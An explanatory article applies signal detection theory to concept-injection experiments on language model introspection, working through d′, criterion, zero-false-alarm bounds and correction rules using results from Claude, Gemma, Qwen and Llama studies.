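# Separating sensitivity from response bias when language models report internal states

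## Asking a model whether a thought was injected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reply fluently in the first person when asked what they are thinking or how sure they are. These replies are weak evidence of what is happening inside a model, because models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own minds, and can reproduce that way of talking whether or not it matches anything inside them. Introspection is hard to test in people too. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists still consider it an elaborate illusion after more than a century of study.

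Researchers can set a language model's internal state and then ask the model about it, which psychologists cannot do with a volunteer. In a technique called concept injection, an experimenter adds a pattern of numbers that represents a known concept to the model's internal activity while the model processes text, and asks whether it detects anything. The experimenter knows which trials included an injection and can therefore score every answer as right or wrong.

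When a model is asked whether a thought was injected, a correct "yes" may come from detecting the injected thought or from a general tendency to say yes. A "no" may come from missing the thought or from a trained reluctance to report it. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago when they asked people to listen for faint tones. They use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a listener distinguishes a tone from silence and how willing the listener is to say "yes".

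### Activations, concept vectors and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To turn input tokens into an output token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens to neural activity in a brain. It does this in a series of layers, each of which takes the current list for a token, computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so anything an experimenter adds at one layer is passed on to all the layers after it.

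A list of numbers is also a vector, a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts have a direction that researchers can find. To find the direction for a single word, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the model a request of the form "Tell me about dust" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Much of that recording reflects only that someone has asked for information and an answer is due. Lindsey therefore ran the same request with 100 other words and subtracted the average of those recordings to get the concept vector for the original word. For some early examples, Lindsey used a pair of contrasting texts instead. Subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capitals gives a vector for "all caps".

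To inject a concept, the experimenter replaces h, the residual stream at the chosen layer, with h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a paper on training small models to introspect, scales each vector to length one before multiplying it by α. When researchers skip this step, the same α can add a vector of a different length, so injection strengths are hard to compare across papers.

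After its last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model is more likely to produce tokens with higher logits, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much more likely. At temperature 0, the model always produces the top-scoring token. At temperature 1, the odds between two tokens equal e raised to the difference between their logits. So if "yes" scores 2 points above "no", the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the model says "yes" on 88% of runs, ignoring all other tokens. A single answer doesn't show that margin, so experimenters run many trials and count the answers.

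How a model describes itself depends heavily on its training. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a system that predicts what comes next. Post-training turns that system into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and describes itself consistently. Two models with the same pretraining but different post-training can respond quite differently to a question about their thoughts.

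### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested nine of the company's publicly released Claude models, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.1. The appendix to the 2025 web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the full prompt. In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of models) who can inject patterns or "thoughts" into the network. The user says that this will happen on 50% of trials and that the other 50% will be controls. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

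The vector injection starts at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues through the question and the whole answer, so it does not affect how the model processes the preceding explanation.

Lindsey drew 50 words at random, among them dust, origami, avalanches, sadness, poetry, algorithms and bread, and computed a vector for each. The sweep covered strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the depth of each model. Every combination of model, layer and strength got 50 trials at temperature 1, with the concept drawn at random from the list. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it met four conditions:

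- It answers yes.
- It names the right concept.
- It reports the detection before it mentions the concept.
- It is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

The rule about order matters because a model under injection tends to drift into talking about the concept, and it could then infer from its own words that something is off. In one reply, the model denied any injected thought, used the word "amphitheaters" in the next sentence, remarked that this was odd and reversed its denial. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same inference. A model that reports the injection before mentioning the concept must be relying on something internal.

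At the best setting, Opus 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of injection trials, or about ten of 50. This probably overstates the model's success rate a little, because it is the result from the best of many settings. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well; Lindsey used 2 for the main analyses. On 100 trials with nothing added, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Base models, which have had only pretraining, did, as did some variants that Anthropic post-trained to avoid refusals.

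Most trials failed, in ways that depended on the injection's strength. The model usually denied detecting weak injections. Under strong ones it lost track of the question. When "vegetables" was injected, for example, it replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Between these extremes, the model sometimes denied an injection that had clearly affected its output. With "ocean" injected, one reply was: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it scored above zero in every category of words.

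The vector might merely create pressure to mention the concept, with "yes" as the shortest way to do so. Lindsey tested this explanation by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing. A model under pressure to mention bread could then do so after answering "no". Opus 4.1 still reported detection on 18% of 50 trials, which makes this explanation unlikely. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated yes-or-no questions during injections, to check whether the injections made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

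### Four outcomes, and why one rate is not enough

If the model gives a clear answer, a trial can end in four ways.

| | The model says it detects something | The model says it detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trial | Hit | Miss |
| No-injection trial | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of injection trials on which the model reports detecting something. The false-alarm rate, F, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of no-injection trials on which it does so. The miss rate is 1 − H.

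Suppose an experimenter gives two imaginary models 100 injection trials and 100 no-injection trials each. The first, the yes-sayer, answers yes every time, so it scores 100 hits and 100 false alarms. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses the same case to explain why trials with no intervention are indispensable, because such a model has a perfect detection record but cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The second, the denier, says yes on 8 injection trials and no on all the other trials. It misses 92% of injections, but eight yeses placed at random among the 200 trials would all land on injection trials only about once in 300 attempts.

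The yes-sayer ranks far higher by how often it says yes or by how few injections it misses, but only the denier shows any sign of detecting injections. The denier's 92 misses remain ambiguous, because the count would be the same whether the injection left no usable trace or the model had the information and answered no anyway.

Lindsey's own data include a real example of a yes rate that overstates detection. In a side experiment, Opus 4.1 got no explanation of thought injection, only the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" With a vector added at the same layer and strength as before, it answered yes on 42% of 50 trials. But it also answered yes 20% of the time without an injection, and only 2 of the 50 replies under injection resembled awareness of the concept. The 42% figure is therefore not enough to show that the vaguer question doubled the model's ability to detect injections.

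The 20% from the main experiment needs a different correction because it is not a hit rate. A hit requires only that the model say it detects something. Lindsey's success also requires the right concept, in the right order, in a coherent reply, so a model that correctly reports an injection but guesses the wrong word counts as a failure. The true hit rate of Opus 4.1 can therefore be higher than 20% but not lower. The false-alarm count includes any claim to detect a thought on an empty trial. Lindsey subtracts these false positives from successes to get a net score, which understates how well the model separates the two kinds of trial because the criteria for a success are stricter than those for a false alarm.

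The size of the gap can only be guessed from other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on open Qwen and Llama models and found that they often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B with a nearly identical prompt, using 500 concepts and 100 trials for each. The model reported an injection on 38.2% of trials on average. The share of those reports that also named the concept ranged from 46.9% for rarely detected concepts to 66.1% for concepts detected on at least 90% of trials. If Opus 4.1 had the same proportions, a success rate of 20% would correspond to a hit rate between 30% and 43%. Its proportions may differ, and the calculation leaves out Lindsey's other conditions, but the difference is too large to ignore.

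### Results on newer models

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) dates Claude Opus 4.1 to August 2025. In July 2026 the company introduced Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The 20% figure is therefore several releases old, and it isn't a good basis for assuming that current models would score higher or lower. The closest newer result from the company is Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that Claude can report when someone asks what it is thinking about. This is evidence of some access to internal states, but it doesn't include both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which a detection test needs.

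Outside researchers cannot fill the gap, because adding a vector requires access to a model's activations. They measure detection rates in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their results differ. The Qwen and Llama replication found substantial detection, with no false alarms in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Ferrara tested eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, in more than 78,000 measurements, and none detected changes to its computation better than chance.

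These findings need not conflict. Gemma3-27B is larger than any model Ferrara tested. Ferrara also altered several kinds of internal component while the model answered ordinary benchmark questions, which is a different task from watching for an injected thought it has been told about. Ferrara leaves the question open for larger and closed models. The kind of state may also matter. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain states that changed a model's behaviour, but the model reported them no more often than under matched controls, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

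Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, re-ran the existing set-ups on a wide range of models and called the picture "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models, and that researchers inside the large companies, the only people who can test the models most likely to introspect, now have to show that their models are different.

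## Sensitivity and criterion: the model and its formulas

Signal detection theory converts a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate into two numbers, one for how well the model detects and one for how readily it says yes. Researchers can then compare models that differ in both rates. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman explain its methods in *Detection Theory: A User's Guide*, which reached a third edition in 2022.

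The theory starts from an idea Gustav Fechner published in 1860. When a person lifts the same weight repeatedly, it feels slightly heavier on some lifts than on others, because the nervous system is noisy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out that someone who judges the lighter of two weights to be heavier is not guessing, because it did feel heavier on that occasion. The rate of these errors shows how far apart the two sensations are, relative to the noise.

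### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that on each trial the observer has a single number, the evidence, which tends to be higher when a signal is present. On no-injection trials the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ. On injection trials it follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, μ₁. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

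d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The units of the evidence don't affect the answers, so it is simplest to count in standard deviations from the no-injection mean. The no-injection curve then has its centre at 0 and the injection curve at d′. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, k. The false-alarm rate F is the area of the no-injection curve beyond k, and the hit rate H is the area of the injection curve beyond k. Statisticians write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share above k is Φ(−k), so

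F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z reverses Φ: it takes a share and returns the matching position on the curve. Applying it to both rates gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k and leaves sensitivity alone:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The value of k by itself is a poor measure of bias, because a threshold of 1 is strict for an observer with a d′ of 0.5 and lax for one with a d′ of 4. The criterion, c, is therefore the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2. Adding the two z-scores gives d′ − 2k, and so

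c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0, an observer's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. A positive c indicates a conservative criterion and a negative c a liberal one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the signal and noise distributions are 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold is 0.5 standard deviations above the noise mean. The hit rate is then 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. Their z-scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

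Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the sign of the result. Wixted's encyclopedia entry describes an observer with a liberal bias as having c = −1 but prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give +1. Readers comparing criteria across papers can check the sign using a case where they know the direction of the bias.

Any pair of hit and false-alarm rates yields one d′ and one c, so a single pair cannot show that the model is wrong. The formulas separate sensitivity from bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded answers rather than yes or no.

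### A worked example

In Lindsey's side experiment, Opus 4.1 answered yes to "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. A spreadsheet gives z(0.42) = −0.20 and z(0.20) = −0.84. Both are negative because the model said yes less than half the time on either kind of trial. Then

d′ = −0.20 − (−0.84) = 0.64

c = −½(−0.20 − 0.84) = 0.52

The evidence for "yes" was on average 0.64 standard deviations higher under injection (d′ = 0.64), which is a small separation. An unbiased observer with this d′ would answer correctly on 63% of trials if half of them included an injection, compared with 50% for guessing and 84% for a d′ of 2. The criterion was about half a standard deviation to the conservative side of the midpoint.

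Fifty trials leave both numbers uncertain. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a standard approximation for the variance of d′, which is the sum of two terms:

H(1 − H) / [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₀ φ(z(F))²]

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of injection and no-injection trials, and φ is the height of the bell curve at each z-score. With 50 trials of each kind, the terms are 0.032 and 0.041, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of about 0.27. A 95% interval for d′ therefore runs from roughly 0.11 to 1.17. The standard error of c is half as large, so the interval for c runs from 0.26 to 0.79. Miller (1996) showed in *The sampling distribution of d'* that the approximation is sometimes poor, but it fails mostly when a rate is close to 0 or 1, and neither rate is here.

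The interval excludes zero, so the injections probably made Opus 4.1 say yes more often, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no sensitivity to a moderate amount. The interval covers only repetitions with the same question and word list. d′ measures only how closely the answers follow the injections, so a positive value does not mean that the model recognised anything.

### Why H − F mixes sensitivity with bias

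If the Gaussian model is right, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate changes when only the criterion moves, so it does not fully correct for a tendency to say yes. Lindsey's net score is a difference of this kind. The table illustrates the change with d′ fixed at 0.64.

| Criterion c | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | H − F, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | 94.2% | 82.4% | 12 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 |
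| 0.52 | 42.0% | 20.0% | 22 |
| 1.25 | 17.6% | 5.8% | 12 |
| 2.00 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4 |

The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate falls from 25 points to 4 without any loss of sensitivity. Ranking models by this difference can also put them in the wrong order. A model with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.5 would have a hit rate of 15.9% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, a difference of 14 points. The model in the table's second row is less sensitive, but its difference would be 11 points larger because it has no bias.

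Accuracy has the same defect, because it equals ½ + (H − F)/2 when half the trials include an injection. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a case of this in a benchmark that tests whether language models know when to use a software tool. Averaged over examples that need the tool and examples that don't, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost equal accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the two models need opposite corrections.

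H − F is the right measure if detection is all or nothing. Under this theory, with probability q the observer knows for certain which kind of trial it is facing, and otherwise it guesses yes with probability g. Then H = q + (1 − q)g and F = (1 − q)g, so H − F equals q whatever the guessing rate. Wixted objects that such measures usually rest on this strong assumption, and that researchers who choose them to avoid theory rarely notice it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the assumption holds in people, because they cannot observe the evidence directly. An experimenter can read a language model's scores for "yes" and "no", and those scores are graded. This favours the continuous model for a single concept, although a mixture of easily detected and undetectable concepts could look all-or-nothing when pooled.

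### The best criterion for a given injection rate

Whether a criterion is too strict depends on how common injections are. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion from the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the signal curve at the observed evidence divided by the height of the noise curve. If x is the evidence measured from the midpoint, dividing one bell curve by the other gives a likelihood ratio of e raised to the power d′x. Let p be the share of trials with an injection. By Bayes' rule, an injection is the more probable explanation when

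p · e^(d′x) > 1 − p

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the criterion that makes the fewest errors:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At p = 0.5, the rate given in Lindsey's main prompt, the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is also zero, whatever the observer's sensitivity. An observer who believed the prompt and weighted misses and false alarms equally should therefore show no bias. In the main experiment, however, Opus 4.1 raised no false alarms but denied some injections at strengths that were sufficient for other concepts, which puts its criterion above zero. The criterion's exact value is hard to estimate because a false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z-score without a correction.

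The best criterion is much stricter when injections are rare and sensitivity is low. With injections on 10% of trials and a d′ of 0.64, it is 3.43, and an observer using it would report fewer than one in a thousand injections. With a d′ of 2, it is 1.10, and the observer would report 46% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. A model that almost never reports an injection may therefore be responding optimally to weak evidence, if it assigns injections a low prior probability. Landy notes that people are bad at choosing a criterion when one kind of trial is much more common than the other, so there is little reason to assume that language models use the best one.

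The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm is r times as bad as a miss, the best criterion rises by ln(r)/d′. The value of 0.52 from the side experiment would be ideal for an observer who expected injections on 42% of trials, or for one who expected them on half the trials and considered false alarms 1.4 times as bad as misses. The question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" didn't specify how often injections occurred or how bad each error was, so we can't tell which of these assumptions, if either, the measured criterion reflects.

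### Where the noise comes from

In a hearing test, some of the noise comes from outside the listener and some from the listener's nervous system, which responds differently to identical tones. A language model has no close counterpart to this internal noise. Given the same prompt and injected vector, it computes practically the same scores for its first output token every time. The variation between trials therefore has other sources, and the meaning of d′ depends on what they are.

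Token sampling is one source of variation. At temperature 1, identical scores can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. If nothing else varies, d′ measures how much one particular vector changes the chance of a "yes" in one particular prompt.

Most experiments also vary the concept, and this can matter far more than sampling. In the Gemma3-27B test from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model never reported 63 of the 500 concepts, and it reported 55 of them on at least 90% of trials. If every concept had the average detection rate of 38.2%, chance would leave nearly all the measured rates between 24% and 53%. The concepts it detected easily tended to be vivid and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. Those it never reported included irony, karma, pillows and silk. A d′ from trials that mix such concepts measures how well the model separates a randomly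 drawn concept from no concept. It therefore depends on the word list as well as on the model, and a list with more easily detected concepts would raise it.

The concept also varies across injection trials, which widens the distribution of evidence on those trials only, contrary to the assumption of equal widths. Unequal widths occur in language models on other tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer factual questions and used the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, this evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

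Prompt wording is another source of variation, and most injection experiments hold it nearly constant. Lindsey used one or a few templates for each experiment and warns that the results may depend significantly on that choice. Drawing a new wording for each trial would widen both distributions, because some wordings produce more yeses than others whether or not there is an injection. The same model could therefore have a high d′ with one fixed prompt and a low d′ across many. The d′ across many wordings would show whether the model can detect injections however someone asks, which is closer to what people usually mean by an ability.

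When another model grades free-text replies, its mistakes also add noise. A d′ of 0.64 can therefore reflect different abilities in two papers, even for the same model.

### When sampling is the only noise

For a fixed prompt and a fixed vector, the model's own scores can replace the imaginary evidence. Let L be the yes–no logit difference, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If the model must answer with one of those two words at temperature 1, then

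P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This S-shaped function is the logistic curve. It gives the same probabilities as a threshold model that adds a random amount to L on each trial and returns yes whenever the total exceeds zero. The random amounts follow the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

Solving for L gives ln[P/(1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds of a yes. Write L₁ for the logit difference with the injection and L₀ for the difference without it. The logistic counterparts of d′ and c are

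sensitivity = L₁ − L₀ = ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[F/(1 − F)]

criterion = −½(L₁ + L₀)

Sensitivity is the amount by which the injection changes the yes–no logit difference. Adding a constant b to this difference on every trial raises L₁ and L₀ equally, so sensitivity stays the same and the criterion falls by b. A preference for the word "no" acts as a negative b, as does a trained reluctance to make claims about inner states if that reluctance is equally strong on both kinds of trial.

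For the side experiment, the formulas give an L₁ of −0.32 and an L₀ of −1.39, so the sensitivity is 1.06 logits. The logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, which makes this 0.59 standard deviations, close to the Gaussian 0.64. The conversion is only illustrative because the 42% came from many concepts and Opus 4.1 wrote free replies, which didn't have to start with "yes" or "no".

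The two versions give different results when rates are close to 0 or 1. Suppose training lowers both logit differences by 2. The model would then say yes on 8.9% of injection trials and 3.3% of the others. The logistic sensitivity is still 1.06, but the Gaussian d′ falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Someone using the Gaussian formula would conclude that training had damaged detection, when it had only made the model less likely to say yes on both kinds of trial. This matters in practice because many models in injection experiments have very low false-alarm rates.

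Temperature changes the amount of noise. At temperature T, the model divides every logit by T before sampling, so sensitivity becomes (L₁ − L₀)/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the logit differences from the example would produce yes rates of 34% and 6%, and a d′ of 1.16, nearly double the original. At temperature 0, the model would answer no on every trial because both differences are below zero, and its answers would show no sign of detection. Only the sampling differs between these cases, so d′ alone isn't enough to compare experiments run at different temperatures.

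Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature shifts only the criterion, as changing rewards does for people. Across 168,000 trials, both the criterion and the sensitivity changed. Sensitivity rose with temperature, the opposite of the yes-or-no example above. It rose because a higher temperature changed which answers the models gave and spread out the probabilities used as evidence. Accuracy fell at high temperatures, so the rise in sensitivity does not mean the models knew more.

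Researchers with access to the logits can avoid sampling noise. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) told the model to answer YES or NO, measured the difference between the YES and NO logits at the first answer token, and subtracted the same difference measured without an injection. The result is L₁ − L₀. A single forward pass gives L₁ exactly for one concept, sentence, layer and strength, whereas estimating it from sampled answers would take dozens of trials. The experiment used 10 concepts and 10 sentences at each of 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the remaining variation is between concepts and between sentences.

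### The same criterion on both kinds of trial

All these formulas assume that the threshold is the same on injection trials and no-injection trials. This is usually reasonable in a hearing test, because the listener doesn't know in advance whether a tone is coming, and a faint tone has no obvious way to make them more willing to say yes except by being heard.

An injected vector can act more directly, because it enters the same activations that produce the answer. Researchers already add vectors to activations to move the criterion, which they call steering. Dong and colleagues steered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model toward using tools more often. Its rate of tool use rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering with an emotional direction shifted the criterion of a model that judges hazards from images. Those studies shift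 the criterion on every example in a test, whereas a concept injection experiment adds the vector in only one of the two sets of trials it compares.

Let k₁ be the threshold on injection trials and k₀ the threshold on the others. The earlier derivation then gives

z(H) − z(F) = d′ + (k₀ − k₁)

The threshold no longer cancels. The formula overstates sensitivity if the vector makes the model readier to say yes, so that k₁ is lower than k₀, and understates it if the vector makes the model more reluctant. In the side experiment, a true d′ of zero with a threshold 0.64 lower under injection would produce the same 42% and 20% as a true d′ of 0.64 with an unchanged threshold. More trials would shrink the standard error but would not separate these explanations. To separate them, the experimenter has to test how the vector affects the model's answers to questions unrelated to injected thoughts.

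## Zero false alarms, small samples and pooled concepts

Papers on concept injection often report a false-alarm rate (F) of exactly 0%, which leaves d′ undetermined. The formula for d′ uses z(F), and z(0) is minus infinity because some of the bell curve lies beyond any finite threshold. When F = 0, both d′ and c are therefore infinite, whether the hit rate is 5% or 95%. The logistic version fails too, because the logarithm of zero is also minus infinity.

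When an experiment records no false alarms, a low true rate and too few trials are a more plausible explanation than a true rate of zero. A true rate of zero would mean that the model never raises a false alarm, however many trials the experimenter runs.

### How high the true rate could be

If the true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in N independent trials is (1 − F)^N. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

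F = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If N trials produce no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is close to 3/N for N of 30 or more. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 3.0%, assuming each production model had its own 100 trials. The replication in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* had 50 no-injection trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen, so the bounds are 5.8% and 9.5%. It also ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen, so nearly all the uncertainty about Qwen's d′ comes from the 30 trials without an injection.

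Suppose the hit rate is 20%. The table shows three false-alarm rates that are all compatible with a clean record over 100 trials.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of 0 false alarms in 100 trials | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Sensitivity more than doubles from the first row to the last, although an experiment could easily produce the same data under either of the last two rows. The 20% is Lindsey's success rate for Opus 4.1, and the hit rate is at least that high. If it were 40%, the three values of d′ would be 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8.

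The absence of false alarms is still strong evidence that injections make a "yes" more likely. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 10 of 50 injection trials and raised no false alarms in 100 others. If injections made no difference, the chance of all ten yeses falling on injection trials would be less than 1 in 100,000, which is convincing even after allowing for Lindsey's choice of the best setting. The upper bound on F also gives a lower bound on d′. At its best layer, Qwen reported detection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and even a false-alarm rate of 9.5% would give it a d′ of 1.4. For Llama, with a hit rate of 31.7%, the equivalent lower bound is 1.1.

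Lowering the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 0.5% takes about 600 no-injection trials without a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Reading the probability of "yes" from the logits avoids the need for so many trials if the prompt is fixed and the model must answer with one word.

Running more trials with the same prompt doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate holds for other prompts. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* numbers its trials, and the 0% false-alarm rate for Gemma3-27B covers only the numbers 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range consistently produce false reports. For example, when the prompt says "Trial 30", the model reliably claims to detect a thought about apples. False alarms also became more common in both Gemma3-27B and a large Qwen model when the prompt described injected thoughts as being "on the tip of your tongue".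 The 3/N bound therefore applies only to the kind of trial the experimenter ran, and may not hold if even the trial number changes.

### Corrections and the ceiling they impose

Psychologists usually avoid the infinity by adjusting the counts slightly. One method, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) whether or not any of them is zero. With N₁ injection trials and N₀ no-injection trials, the rates become

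H = (hits + 0.5) / (N₁ + 1) and F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (N₀ + 1)

The other common method replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate that rate. It leaves all other rates unchanged.

For 10 hits in 50 injection trials and no false alarms in 100 trials without injection, the log-linear rule gives a d′ of 1.76 and the 1/(2N) rule gives 1.73. Both rules in effect assume half a false alarm, so their agreement isn't independent support for either number. One real false alarm would lower the 1/(2N) estimate to 1.48, and two would lower it to 1.21.

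The 1/(2N) rule counts zero false alarms as half of one, so for a given hit rate, the corrected d′ rises with the number of no-injection trials. The next table applies the rule to records with no false alarms. The last column gives the highest d′ that an experiment with N trials of each kind can produce.

| N | 95% upper bound on F | F after correction | d′ if H = 20% | Highest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
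| 30 | 9.5% | 1.67% | 1.29 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.00% | 1.48 | 4.65 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.50% | 1.73 | 5.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 2.45 | 6.58 |

Two models with the same hit rate and no false alarms can therefore have quite different d′ values only because one had more control trials.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, tested both rules on simulated experiments with a known true d′, running 10,000 simulations for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always too low, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. The errors were largest when the observer's criterion was far from neutral. With a true d′ of 1 and an observer so lax that its false-alarm rate was 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 in experiments of 100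 trials.

Models in injection experiments tend to have the opposite bias, but the theory is symmetrical, so the error is the same size. An observer with a hit rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% also has a true d′ of 1, and the log-linear rule would give an average estimate of 0.56. A cautious model with a modest ability to detect injections could therefore look about half as sensitive as it is. Researchers who want a conservative estimate have reason to prefer this rule, but no rule can recover information missing from the data. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in simulations that the number of trials and task difficulty can also distort d′.

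The ceiling in the last column explains the highest d′ in Ferrara's paper. Ferrara's main study found no detection in ordinary models, so Ferrara checked whether the test could register detection at all by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to report interventions in 400 directions and testing it on 100 new ones. The model was right on all 100 trials with an intervention and all 100 without, and the paper gives its d′ as 5.1517.

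The paper's Appendix C specifies the 1/(2N) rule, which turns a perfect record into H = 0.995 and F = 0.005, with z-scores of 2.5758 and −2.5758. The difference between these z-scores matches the published value to four decimal places, whereas the log-linear rule would have given 5.158. Under the 1/(2N) rule, 5.15 is the highest score any model could get on this test, and a model that averaged one error per million trials would almost certainly get the same score.

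Ferrara puts an upper bound of roughly 3% on the true error rate, and notes that the usual resampling method gives an interval of zero width because there are no errors to resample. Error rates of 3% on both kinds of trial would give a d′ of about 3.8, which is far above anything in the main study, so the check still works. But the second decimal place in 5.15 carries no information about the model, and neither does the gap between 5.15 and 4.26, the d′ for a perfect record over 30 trials of each kind.

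### Concepts a model always or never reports

The calculations so far use a single hit rate for all concepts, but the rate varies widely. Gemma3-27B nearly always reports some concepts and never reports others. Its average hit rate is 38.2%, and the median concept's rate is 30%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* splits the concepts at a detection rate of 32% into an easier group of 242 and a harder group of 258. In one of its experiments, the groups' average hit rates were 66.1% and 8.8%. A no-injection trial has no concept, so both groups share one false-alarm rate. If that rate is 0.5%, the results are as follows.

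| Concepts | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 242 easier | 66.1% | 2.99 |
| 258 harder | 8.8% | 1.22 |
| All 500 pooled | 36.5% | 2.23 |

The pooled d′ of 2.23 is about three quarters of a standard deviation too low for the first group and a full standard deviation too high for the second. It is also higher than the average of the two groups' values, which is 2.08. Averaging hit rates before converting them to z-scores pulls the result towards a hit rate of 50%, so pooling raises d′ when most concepts are below 50% and lowers it when most are above. d′ also varies widely within each group. At the same false-alarm rate, and with the 1/(2N) rule, d′ would be 5.15 for garlic, which the model reported on all 100 trials, and zero for irony.

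Pooling distorts the criterion as well. The model's threshold, measured from the no-injection mean, is 2.58 in every row of the table, but the implied values of c are 1.08, 1.96 and 1.46. They differ only because c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, which moves when the injection distribution moves, so the differences don't show that the model is more cautious about some concepts than others.

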